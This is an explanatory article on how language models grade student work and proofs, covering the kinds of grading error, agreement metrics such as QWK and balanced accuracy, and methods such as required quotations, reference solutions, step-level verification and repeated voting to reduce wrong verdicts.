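# Reducing hallucinated and wrong judgements when language models grade work

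## How a language model grades work and the ways its verdicts go wrong

A model grader is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a text) that reads a piece of work and returns a score or verdict, usually with reasons. Teachers and exam companies have tried model graders on essays, school exams and university proofs. AI developers use them to measure how often a new model completes its tasks or breaks a safety rule. They run the new model on a large set of prompts and have another model classify its answers. Earlier automatic marking systems computed features of an essay or learned from graded answers, often hundreds for each new question. A language model can grade from written instructions alone, which is much of its appeal, but its verdict is not guaranteed to follow from the work.

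### What goes in and what comes out

The set-up for grading with a language model can be very simple. In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) tested models for the company Medly AI on mock GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Each model received the question, the mark scheme, the pupil's answer and a one-line instruction to mark the answer and return a single whole number. For handwritten answers, the model also received an image.

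Most graders get more than that. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026) allowed for a reference solution, a worked answer from the instructor. Their model transcribed the photographed page and judged each item of the rubric (the written list of criteria and point values) in the same step. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) also showed their grader the student's answers to earlier parts of the same problem.

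A language model grader returns a score, often with a rationale (its reasons for the score) and sometimes with feedback (advice to the student). Rationale and feedback overlap but serve different readers. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, wanted feedback that points to a flaw without giving away the answer, whereas a teacher checking a grade wants the rationale to spell out the flaw. A score alone is easy to produce and to compare with a human mark, but it doesn't show why the student lost a point.

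### One equation and six kinds of failure

Take a four-point question: solve 5 − 2(x − 3) = 3x − 4. The rubric gives one point for removing the bracket, one for collecting terms and two for the value of x. A sign slip costs one point, and later steps that follow correctly from the slip keep theirs. Any valid method earns full marks. A student writes:

```
5 − 2x + 6 = 3x − 4
11 − 2x = 3x − 4
15 = 5x
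x = 3
```

Every line is right, and substituting 3 into the equation gives 5 on both sides. The grader gives 3 out of 4 and explains that the student made a sign error by expanding −2(x − 3) as −2x − 6, but the student wrote +6. This is an invented error, a fault the grader reports that isn't in the work. The complaint is plausible because students often make this mistake at this step, and a teacher marking many scripts might well accept it.

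Older models often reported faults that did not exist. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Estévez-Ayres and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 checked 52 Java programs for three kinds of synchronisation fault. Of these programs, 35 had no such faults. The models often found nearly all the real faults, but at best 44% of the faults they reported were real.

Now suppose another student does write −6 in the first line, then jumps straight to x = 3, and the grader awards all four points. This is a missed error, and the correct final value makes it easy to miss. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared model graders with expert markers on human solutions. In its case studies, the model tended to be lenient when a response took a plausible approach or reached the correct final answer.

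Misread handwriting can produce the same complaint that the first student received. The plus sign photographs badly, and the grader takes it for a minus and reports a sign error. A better photograph would help here, but it would do nothing for an invented error on a typed page. Levine and colleagues separated the two causes by reading the models' output for each disagreement with the instructors across 600 submissions from two university courses. For Gemini 3 Flash, the best of their three models (all since superseded), 87% of the errors came from transcription and the rest from the rubric. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) reports that final answers are especially prone to misreading because they have little context around them. In the middle of a derivation, the next line helps show what was written. For example, the 11 in the student's second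 line makes sense only if the first line had +6.

A third student substitutes u = x − 3, gets 5 − 2u = 3u + 5, and concludes that u = 0 and x = 3. The substitution leaves no bracket to remove, but the grader withholds the point for removing it, even though the rubric allows any valid method. The grader has read the work correctly but misapplied a criterion. Levine and colleagues found a similar error. Their rubric for one question explicitly accepted a vector or its negation, but GPT-5.1 still sometimes failed students who had reversed the sign.

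Wrong severity is harder to establish. Suppose a student writes −6 and then works without further mistakes to x = 3/5, an answer that earns 3 under the rubric. The grader finds the slip and describes it accurately, but gives the answer 1. Mahinpei and colleagues saw this pattern when they compared o3-mini, an older model, with teaching assistants on 30 submissions to a five-part problem in an undergraduate proof course. The model often identified a genuine mistake but chose too low a rubric level for it. When rating the quality of the solutions, a graduate and an undergraduate assistant chose the same level 87% of the time, while the graduate assistant and the model agreed 67% of the time. *RealMath-Eval* includes cases in which the model identified the student's key error but scored the answer too high. A grader's ability to find errors is therefore poor evidence that it knows how many marks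 to deduct for them.

In the last failure, the grader gives the right score for a wrong reason. It gives the x = 3/5 answer 3 points, as a teacher would, but says the student dropped the minus sign before 2x in the second line, when the sign is there. Any comparison of scores counts this as a success, but the student tries to fix a line that was correct. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between correct verdicts and correct reasons on 888 model-written proofs that experts had annotated. GPT-5.5, since superseded, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs at its highest reasoning setting, but only 55.1% for reasons that matched the experts' analysis. Models trained specifically to verify proofs have the same problem.

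### Which failures count as hallucination

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses "hallucination" in its strict sense, as the opposite of faithfulness, which means staying consistent with the text supplied to the model. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the term later spread to output that is simply untrue. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) includes both senses, which it calls faithfulness hallucination and factuality hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025) separates the two again and reserves the term for output inconsistent with the user's input or the training data.

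For a grader, the source is the question, the rubric, the reference solution and, above all, the student's work. The claim that the first student wrote −6 contradicts the page, so it is a hallucination in the strict sense. If the grader had copied +6 correctly and then said that −2 times −3 makes −6, it would still have invented an error, but it would have been faithful to the page and wrong about arithmetic. *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider set of labels for feedback on student work. Under these labels, the misquotation conflicts with the input and the bad arithmetic conflicts with known facts, and there is another label for feedback that contradicts itself.

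The false rationale about the dropped minus sign is also a strict hallucination, despite the correct score. Misread handwriting is a borderline case. It fits Qian and colleagues' definition of an input conflict, but a tired human might also mistake a smudged plus for a minus. Invented text is a clearer case. Levine and colleagues found that models grading blurred or rotated photographs sometimes supplied text that was not there, and that this text sometimes resembled the reference solution and raised the score. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem without handwriting in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*. When they submitted the single word "solution" as an answer, Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, sometimes reconstructed a correct justification from the reference answer. A grader can therefore miss an error because it hallucinates parts of the reference answer in the student's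 work.

Otherwise, missed errors are ordinary misjudgements, as are misapplied criteria and wrong severity. *HalluScore* (2026) describes hallucinations as only one kind of error. The distinction matters because a claim about what is on the page can be checked against the page, but rereading cannot settle whether to deduct one point or three for a slip. Some hallucinations are also more harmful than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes feedback that brought birds and fishes into a statistics question about owners of dogs and cats. A student will notice that mistake but is more likely to miss an invented sign error.

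### Comparing scores with human marks

Suppose a teacher and three model graders mark the same five answers out of 4.

| Grader | Marks | Exact agreement | MAE | Correlation | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 | | | | |
| A | 3, 4, 3, 3, 1 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| C | 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Exact agreement is the share of answers to which the model and the teacher give the same mark. Grader B has the highest exact agreement, with only one miss. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference between the two marks, in points. It is 0.4 for both A and B, because A's two one-point misses add up to the same total as B's single two-point miss.

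Correlation measures whether the marks rise and fall together, so grader C has a perfect correlation even though it marks everyone one point too low. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of grading in law, makes the same point with grades that are three points too high, which doesn't affect a ranking but can decide whether a student passes. For this reason some studies, including *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), also report the average difference with its sign, so that a negative value means the grader is harsh. This average is −1 for C and 0 for A, because A gave one mark that was too low and one that was too high, and the two errors cancel out.

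Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is the usual measure of agreement for scores on an ordered scale. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) defines it as one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, with each gap between marks weighted by its square. For grader A the squared gaps are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, an average of 0.4. The chance figure is the average squared gap over all 25 pairings of the teacher's five marks with A's five marks, which is 2.32. A's QWK is 1 − 0.4/2.32, or 0.83. Grader B has the same MAE, but its single two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss, so its QWK is 0.69. A value of 1 means identical marks and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) says that people generally accept values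 above 0.70 in operational scoring and regard values above 0.80 as strong.

QWK can also mislead when scores are strongly skewed, as *Exposía* (2026) warns. If a teacher gives 4 points to nine answers and 3 to the tenth, and a grader gives 4 to all ten, they agree on nine answers and differ by one point on the other. QWK is still 0, because a grader that always gives the same mark agrees with the teacher no more often than expected by chance.

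The number of possible marks also affects accuracy. When Deng and colleagues had the same model grade short science answers with five labels instead of two, its accuracy fell from 76% to 57%. Rates of exact agreement on a two-mark question and a forty-mark essay are therefore hardly comparable.

### When most of the work is flawed

Many graders return only pass or fail, and two rates describe how well they do. The false-fail rate is the share of correct work that the grader fails, and the catch rate is the share of flawed work that it fails. Proof-checking studies usually report a true positive rate, which is the share of correct proofs that pass (one minus the false-fail rate), and a true negative rate, which is the same as the catch rate.

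Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, mixes the two in proportions that depend on the test set. Here are two graders on 100 proofs, 90 of them flawed:

| Grader | False-fail rate | Catch rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails everything | 100% | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Reads the proofs | 10% | 80% | 81% | 85% |

Accuracy can rank a useless grader above a useful one. A grader can score well by failing everything when most of the work is wrong, or by passing everything when most of it is correct. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) gives an example of the second case, in which a rater who accepts every answer is 90% accurate because 90% of the answers are right. Balanced accuracy avoids both problems by averaging the share of wrong work that the grader catches with the share of correct work that it passes. *VerifierBench* (2026) rescales balanced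 accuracy so that always giving the same verdict scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 100.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show the same thing with real graders. On 1,000 model responses, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule, one grader found 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the clean responses; another found 57% and cleared 92%. The second grader had higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, but the first had higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. They argue for balanced accuracy because, when two models differ in how often they produce flawed work, the difference a grader reports is the true difference multiplied by a factor equal to its catch rate minus its false-fail rate. The careful grader in the table, with a catch rate of 80% and a false-fail rate of 10%, would report a true gap of 20 percentage points as 14, and the grader that fails everything would report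 no gap.

The share of flawed work still matters to the people who receive the grades. Suppose 180 of 200 students solve the equation correctly, and a grader has a false-fail rate of 5% and a catch rate of 90%. Both rates look respectable, but the grader fails 9 correct answers and 18 flawed ones, so a third of its fails are wrong.

### The limits of the human reference

All these measures need a human mark to compare with, and human markers disagree. Fox and colleagues had two qualified examiners independently mark each of 32,534 answers. The QWK between the examiners was 0.84 in mathematics and 0.65 in English. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh, 2026) reports an average gap of 2.61 points out of 35 between the two human grades given to each of 570 students in a computer vision exam. Disagreement is worse in law. Nagl cites a German mock exam in which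 15 or 16 graders marked each script, and the highest and lowest grades for a script were on average 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale.

*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) therefore first measures the consistency of three human examiners and treats it as a reliability ceiling for the models. The idea is sound, but the true ceiling is higher than the examiners' agreement with each other. Suppose each examiner's mark is the mark the answer deserves plus an independent error of the same typical size. If two such examiners correlate at 0.65, a grader that made no errors would correlate with either of them at only about 0.81, the square root of 0.65. (For QWK the figure is about 0.79.) A model can therefore agree with examiners better than they agree with each other, as the best models did in Fox and colleagues' study, and still make many mistakes.

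The choice of reference can also make a model look better than it is. If two graders differ by 2.61 points, each is only about 1.3 points from their midpoint. Nagl finds that studies of legal grading often compare the model with the mean or majority of human graders but compare the humans with one another, which is not a like-for-like comparison.

Sometimes an answer has no single right mark. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2018, *Marking consistency metrics*) analysed 16.4 million marking events for Ofqual, England's exam regulator. Most involved answers that senior examiners had marked in advance and mixed into other examiners' work. The chance that a candidate receives the "definitive" grade, the grade based on the senior examiners' marks, ranged from 0.96 in a mathematics qualification to 0.52 in an English language and literature qualification. They add that some answers have more than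 one legitimate mark, and that the definitive mark may itself be wrong when most examiners settle on a different one.

Human labels contain errors even in mathematics. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, rechecked 20 olympiad-level proofs that human graders had marked correct and GPT-5, since superseded, had rejected. They judged that nine contained critical errors the human graders had missed, nine had minor faults that a strict marker might fail and a lenient one might pass, and the model's objections to the other two were nonsense. For a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they judged 18 of 20 such objections to be nonsense. The benchmark had counted all 40 rejections as false fails.

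## Tying each mark to evidence in the work

In the algebra example, the grader took a point off for a line that the student never wrote, and nothing in the set-up stopped it. Several filters act while the grader is still forming its verdict, requiring it to justify each point with a reason that a person or a program can check against the student's work.

### Splitting the rubric into checks

The usual first step is to rewrite the rubric as checks, criteria with a yes-or-no answer. For 5 − 2(x − 3) = 3x − 4, the four points could become three checks:

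- Does the work deal with the bracket correctly, by expanding it or by another valid method? (1 point)
- Does it collect like terms correctly, starting from its own previous line? (1 point)
- Does it give the value of x that follows from its own previous line? (2 points)

A program then adds up the points, which Nagl recommends because language models make mistakes in addition. The student who wrote −6 and worked correctly to x = 3/5 fails one check and passes two, so the score is 3. The grader can no longer give 1 after finding the slip. The wording of the first check also protects the student who substituted u = x − 3. A grader could instead mark that check "not applicable", which Nagl wants to keep separate from "not met", but then the teacher has to decide whether the answer is out of 3 or 4.

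Checks alone may not improve the scores. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of scoring student essays from the ASAP 2.0 collection. With GPT-4o, an older model, asking for one overall score gave a QWK of 0.44 against human marks, and an existing checklist method gave 0.45. Their own system, RULERS, reached 0.71. It writes a checklist once, reuses it unchanged for every essay, makes the grader cite evidence from the essay, and then adjusts the scores to fit human marks on 200 essays. The other methods had no such adjustment in this comparison, so the gap between 0.45 and 0.71 doesn't measure what evidence contributes, although Hong and colleagues report from further tests that the adjustment can't explain the whole gain. Nagl adds that splitting criteria into ever smaller items does not always help, and the number of checks can also change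 how strict a grader is.

### Asking for a quotation

The next filter requires the grader to give evidence for each decision. Under a prompt template in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), the grader must assign credit for each criterion, give evidence from the response, and flag ambiguous cases. It must not infer reasoning that is not present. Instructors who review a flagged response then check whether the rationale cites what the student wrote.

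The evidence can be a location or a quotation. RULERS splits an essay into sentences or paragraphs and has the grader cite from those units. Line numbers are convenient, but a line number alone is a weak test, because line 1 always exists and "sign error in line 1" passes even if the line has no error. A quotation is a stronger test because it can be checked against the student's work. To justify its complaint about the first student, the grader would have to quote 5 − 2x − 6 = 3x − 4, which is not on the page. If it quotes the real line, with +6, the teacher can see at once that the complaint is wrong.

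Requiring quotations for deductions helps prevent invented errors. To reduce missed errors, the grader also has to justify the points it gives. In Nagl's design, the grader quotes the passage that earns each credit. Under this rule, it could not award the point for collecting terms to the student who wrote −6 and jumped straight to x = 3, because the student wrote no line collecting them. The rule would also have caught the grader that filled out the one-word answer "solution" from the reference answer, because the words it rewarded were not in the student's text.

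Nagl points out that when a step is missing, the grader has nothing to quote and can only give a reason. The grader could still name the two lines where the step should have come between, so the teacher at least knows where to look.

### Supplying a reference solution

A grader given only the question has to infer what a good answer contains. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, measured how much a reference solution and a rubric help. Experts scored 435 proofs, which three models had written for 145 competition problems, on a scale from 0 to 7. With only the problem and the proof, the scores from o3 (since superseded) differed from the experts' by 1.68 points on average. A reference solution reduced this error to 1.33, a rubric for the problem to 1.07, and the two together to 0.96. Without either, o3 gave weak proofs,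 those the experts scored from 0 to 2, an average of 1.7 points too many.

The rubric helped partly because it reflected the same standard the human markers used. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different rubric for the same problems, its accuracy fell, even though the experts had not strictly followed the original rubric.

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *REFGRADER*, built a system that derives the rubric from reference solutions. It starts with a collection of correct solutions from a mathematics forum and works in five steps:

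1. Group the reference solutions by method.
2. Find the group closest to the proof that needs a grade.
3. Break the chosen reference into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. Distribute seven points among them.
5. Look for errors in the proof, both directly and by comparison with the reference, and award the points.

They tested the system with Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, on two sets of model-written proofs. The first had 90 proofs for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist. The second came from 385 proofs on the website MathArena, after they had removed some of the many that scored zero.

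| Grading method | MathArena MAE | MathArena QWK | Shortlist MAE | Shortlist QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 2.32 | 0.36 | 1.76 | 0.43 |
| With a matching reference | 2.27 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 0.55 |
| With a reference and derived rubric | 1.49 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| The same, with points for milestones | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.71 |

The single call in the first row did worse than a grader that gave every proof the same average mark would have done, since the human scores on MathArena had a mean absolute deviation of 1.87. It almost never gave less than 3, even to proofs that made no progress. A reference solution alone hardly helped on MathArena, and most of the improvement came with the rubric. In the last row, a proof earns points for establishing the reference's intermediate statements, or equivalent ones, by any method. Averaging several grades from the single call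 did not produce a comparable gain.

However, reference solutions can lead a grader to penalise valid work that uses a different method. RefGrader counts a contradiction with the reference as an error, so its accuracy depends heavily on finding a reference that uses the same method as the student. If every reference for the equation expands the bracket, none will have a line corresponding to 5 − 2u = 3u + 5, and a grader may treat that line as a fault. A larger collection might include the substitution, but not a method that nobody has thought of yet. Nagl describes this problem in a benchmark of German legal case solutions, where the model grader and the human graders disagreed most on presentation and on results that students had reached by a different route from the reference.

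Prompt writers try to stop graders from penalising valid work that differs from the reference solution. A grader prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) calls the reference "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity", meaning that matching it is enough to earn credit but isn't required. Mahinpei and colleagues told their grader twice in one prompt, the second time in capitals, that the submission did not have to match the sample solution, so that students would not lose marks for using a different method from the instructor's. Human graders in *QEDBENCH* (2026) had the same instruction. They judged whether the submitted proof was sound and gave full credit to complete proofs that used other methods.

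When Ma and colleagues told o3 to follow the rubric literally instead of accepting valid alternatives, its mean absolute error rose from 0.96 to 1.10 and its scores became 0.3 points too low on average. The same instruction reduced the error of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini by about 0.1 points. Both had been too generous, and the instruction lowered their scores. Even where the average error fell, the instruction could still have led to unfairly low marks for the few people who solved a problem in an unusual way.

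### Rejecting quotations that the work does not contain

Once the grader has to quote, a program can search the work for each quotation, though it needs to allow for some differences. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used three kinds of match on medical texts: an exact copy, a copy that differs only in capitals, minor symbols or formatting, and a copy with an ellipsis in the middle. For algebra, the program should ignore spaces and treat a hyphen as a minus sign, but it must not ignore a sign.

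The simplest response to a failed quotation is to strike out the deduction, which gives the first student the correct 4 out of 4. However, a grader can misquote a line that really does contain an error, and striking out the deduction then leaves that error unmarked. Nagl treats a failed quotation as a fault of the grading system, never of the candidate. The system runs the grader again, withholds a grade or passes the script to the examiner.

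A program may be more reliable than a second model for this comparison. Yamauchi, Flanagan and colleagues (2025), in *A Rubric-based LLM Automatic Grading of Mathematical Reasoning in Self-explained Answers*, tested both on the simpler task of counting marks. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, graded 12 written explanations by pupils aged 13 and 14 against five yes-or-no criteria. Each output had to contain exactly five marks, one per criterion, or the system would ask for a new output. A program that counted the marks was right on all 36 outputs, while a language model given the same job was right on 33 (91.7%).

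Twelve explanations are a tiny sample, and this program checked only the format, so it would have passed five wrong marks. The result still supports using code wherever a fixed rule can answer the question.

For a simple equation, a program can also check the mathematics by substituting the solution into each line. Here the solution is x = 3, which makes the two sides of every line in the first student's work equal, so the alleged sign error isn't there. In the line 5 − 2x − 6 = 3x − 4, the two sides come to −7 and 5, so that error is real. Essays and most written proofs can't be checked this way.

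Nagl separates three questions: whether the quoted passage exists, whether it means what the grader says, and whether it justifies the points. Searching the work for the quotation settles only the first. A law student may state a rule only to reject it, so a grader could quote the rule accurately and still misread the student's position. In the algebra example, a grader could quote 11 − 2x = 3x − 4 exactly and still wrongly say that the student dropped the minus sign before 2x.

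Zhang and colleagues tested whether genuine quotations support the claims they accompany, though not in grading. Fourteen models answered 222 questions about four medical guidelines and had to back each claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but another model, acting as judge, found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5.4's figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. Newer models have superseded both. Most of the claims that weren't fully supported had partial support, and searching the same guideline sections for better passages raised Claude Opus 5's figure to 85.1%, so many of the claims were defensible but came with too little evidence. For a teacher, this means that a genuine quotation is weak evidence for a deduction, though a deduction with a poor quotation may still be correct.

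### When the transcription is wrong

Handwriting creates a further problem because the program compares the quotation with a typed copy of the page. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,334 handwritten solutions by 29 students in a university course on electrical circuits. One model transcribed each solution and described its diagrams in words. GPT-5.1 then graded the transcription using a reference solution and a rubric for the problem. Newer models have since replaced all the main ones in this study.

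In one case, a student wrote −15 but the transcription had −5. A grader given such a line marks the equation wrong, deducts points and quotes the line as evidence. An exact search of the transcription finds the quotation, because the grader copied it from there.

Sun and colleagues had experts correct the transcriptions of 513 solutions to count the errors. Gemini 3 Pro Preview made at least one error in 38% of the solutions and GPT-5.1 in 72%. Only 8% of Gemini's errors and 18% of GPT-5.1's led to a wrong grade. On the strictest measure, the grader had to report the same kinds of fault as an expert, with the same deductions. It did so for 62% of the solutions with GPT-5.1's transcriptions, 74% with Gemini's and 74% with the experts' corrected ones. Even with perfect transcription, the grader would therefore disagree with the expert on about a quarter of the solutions. A graduate student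 who marked the original pages agreed with the expert on 81%.

Experts turned the errors they had seen into a list of warning signs. GPT-5.1 then checked the other 821 solutions, looking only at those that had lost points. It used the list to flag passages that the transcriber had probably misread, and rated its confidence in each flag as high or low. Solutions with a low-confidence flag went to a teaching assistant. GPT-5.1 regraded the rest, with instructions to disregard the flagged passages even where they conflicted with the reference solution.

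On the strict measure, agreement rose from 69.9% to 74.4% when Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed the solutions, and from 66.9% to 75.8% when GPT-5.1 did. The teaching assistant graded 3.3% and 4.4% of the solutions, respectively. Even if the teaching assistant corrected a wrong grade every time, automatic regrading produced at least 1.2 and 4.5 percentage points of the gains.

The method skips solutions with full marks, so it can't catch a transcriber that silently corrects a student's mistake. It may also leave a student's real mistake unpenalized if it looks like a misreading.

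### Checking a proof step by step

A grader that reads a long proof all at once can miss an error in a single sentence. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, had a model check each step separately. The model writes out the step's reasoning in more detail and lists the earlier statements, outside theorems, and routine background that the step relies on. Every outside theorem needs a proof or a precise source.

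The model may call a step flawed only if it can identify a "flaw witness", such as a false statement, an invalid inference or a misapplied theorem. It therefore has to say exactly what is wrong with a line as well as quote it. Before rejecting the proof, it tries to overturn its own finding.

Sun tested the method on 21 proofs of research-level problems, 11 of them valid, with the GPT-5.4 generation of models, since superseded. The method caught all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the valid ones. The same model without these rules, reading one sentence at a time, caught 9 and accepted 9. Both were right on 18 of 21, while GPT-5.4 reading each proof as a whole averaged 16. Reading in small pieces seems to account for the gain in accuracy, while the extra rules helped the model catch one more invalid proof but made it reject one more valid one. The sample is too small to say much more.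 Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when Sun asked it only to find flaws or nontrivial gaps, though it may have seen material about these proofs during training.

The three valid proofs that the method rejected relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. In two of them, the model flagged that certain diagonal entries of a matrix could be zero. The definition allows zeros there, but specialists assume they don't occur. The method also rejects a proof after five rounds without progress, so a proof can fail even when the model has found no flaw witness.

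In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite the proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The model then checks one module at a time, assuming that the results the module uses are correct, and a final call traces the reported errors back to the original text. In one olympiad proof, an early result showed only that a set could not contain both d and −d. A later lemma used it as if all nonzero members of the set had the same sign. With the early result stated next to the lemma, the model caught the mistake.

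On 200 competition proofs, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the flawed steps over eight runs, whether it read the modules or the original proofs. It wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof when it read the modules. Both methods did much worse on 100 research papers, missing about 40% of the 109 errors that the papers' authors had later disclosed, even after eight runs.

Barkallah and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 research proofs in which expert referees had described 24 errors. Here the model had to quote the faulty passage and explain the fault. In a single run, it found 66% of the errors with the modules and 54% without. About 77% of its complaints matched a referee's with the modules and 76% without, so nearly a quarter didn't match in either case. Newer models have since replaced both GPT models.

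Rewriting carries the same risk as transcribing handwriting. The model can hide a real error by filling a gap, or garble a step and create an error the author never made. Barkallah and colleagues therefore have the model compare its version with the original and patch the differences. Without this comparison, results on the competition proofs got worse but were still better than those from reading the original proof directly.

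## Grading the same answer several times

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a grader may give an answer 4 points in one run and 3 in the next. If it hallucinates the sign error in the first student's algebra in one run out of five, a teacher who runs it once has a 20% chance of taking a point off a correct answer. The teacher could instead run it five times, in separate calls so that no verdict influences another, and combine the results. How much this helps depends on how the results are combined and on whether the runs make mistakes on the same answers.

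### Majority, veto and mean

Under majority voting, the most common verdict wins. If each of five runs is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three runs are. The chance of exactly three correct runs is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 20.5%. For exactly four it is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 41.0%, and for all five it is 0.8⁵, or 32.8%. These add up to about 94%, so voting cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6%.

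Pessimistic verification, which Huang and colleagues studied on proofs, works like a veto: the work fails if any run finds a fault. Take the careful grader from the earlier example, with a false-fail rate of 10% and a catch rate of 80%, and assume again that its mistakes are independent:

| Rule | False-fail rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 10% | 80% |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | 94% |
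| Fail if any of five finds a fault | 41% | 99.97% |

The table's case for the majority assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that every run catches the same 70% of the flawed proofs and has a one in three chance of catching each of the others. One run still catches 80% overall. The majority of five catches only 76%, because most runs miss the subtle flaws and outvote the run that finds them. The veto catches 96%.

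Majority voting removes invented errors that appear in only a few runs, but it can also discard real errors found in only a few runs. The veto reduces missed errors but raises the false-fail rate, because each extra run gives the model another chance to invent an error.

For marks on a scale, the teacher can also take the mean. If the runs' random errors are independent, the typical error of the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so four runs halve it. Averaging doesn't remove a constant bias, so Grader C, which marked everyone one point too low, would still be one point too low after a hundred runs. The mean is also too low for a perfect answer whenever some runs invent errors, because no run can give more than the top mark to make up for them. If a perfect answer gets 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3 out of 4, the mean is 3.6, whereas the majority mark is 4.

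### Errors that every run repeats

The 94% figure assumes that the runs' errors are independent. If the grader is instead always wrong on 10% of the answers and right 8 times in 9 on the rest, one run is still right 80% of the time (0.9 × 8/9). Five runs give a correct majority on 98.8% of the easier answers, or 89% of all answers. More runs bring the overall figure closer to 90% but cannot raise it above that.

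If the transcription turns a student's plus sign into a minus, every run that reads the transcription will find a sign error. A grader that misunderstands a criterion may also misapply it every time. Disagreement between runs can show a teacher which answers to check, but it won't reveal errors that every run makes.

Bhandari and Pardos (2025), in *Can Language Models Grade Algebra Worked Solutions?*, tested majority voting on 18,000 answers. Six older language models had each answered 20 college algebra questions 150 times, and people had marked every answer right or wrong. Three OpenAI models, all since superseded, then graded each answer against the answer key, first once and then ten times with a majority vote.

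| Grader | Agreement, one run | Agreement, majority of ten | Share of disagreements removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.42% | 94.47% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 92.26% | 93.07% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 90.64% | 91.93% | 14% |

Using ten times as many runs removed at most a seventh of the disagreements with people. Many of the remaining disagreements were on a few questions. On one question, people marked 17% of the answers correct, while GPT-4o marked 44% correct in one run and 45% after voting. Its agreement with people stayed at 67%.

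On another question, people had failed 94 of the 900 answers, but each of the three graders passed 88 of those 94 after voting. Bhandari and Pardos did not look into the individual disagreements, so some of the human marks may be wrong. Either way, ten votes could not correct a verdict that hardly varied from one vote to the next. The task was also narrower than most grading, because the models only had to decide whether an answer matched the key.

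Repeated grading helps much more when the grader is erratic. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) used a small model, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B, to score proofs from 0 to 7 with a rubric. On 90 proofs that people had graded, scores from a single run had a correlation of 0.56 with the human grades, and about eight were far off. Averaging five runs raised the correlation to 0.73.

These two figures also give a rough estimate of how much averaging can help. If all runs are equally noisy and any two of them correlate at ρ, averaging n runs multiplies the correlation with the human grade by √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)). The rise from 0.56 to 0.73 implies that ρ is about 0.5. Under these assumptions, the correlation with the human grade would level off at about 0.79, however many runs were averaged.

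### Errors that different models share

A panel of different models should do better than one model run several times, if the models make different mistakes. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, the mean of the scores from Nemotron and two Gemini models, both since superseded, correlated with the human grades at 0.80. This was slightly better than the panel's best single member, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.77.

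*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much models' errors overlap, on a task other than grading. Nine now-superseded models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The most common label among 100 people counted as correct. If the models had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time, even after allowing for some pairs being harder than others. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

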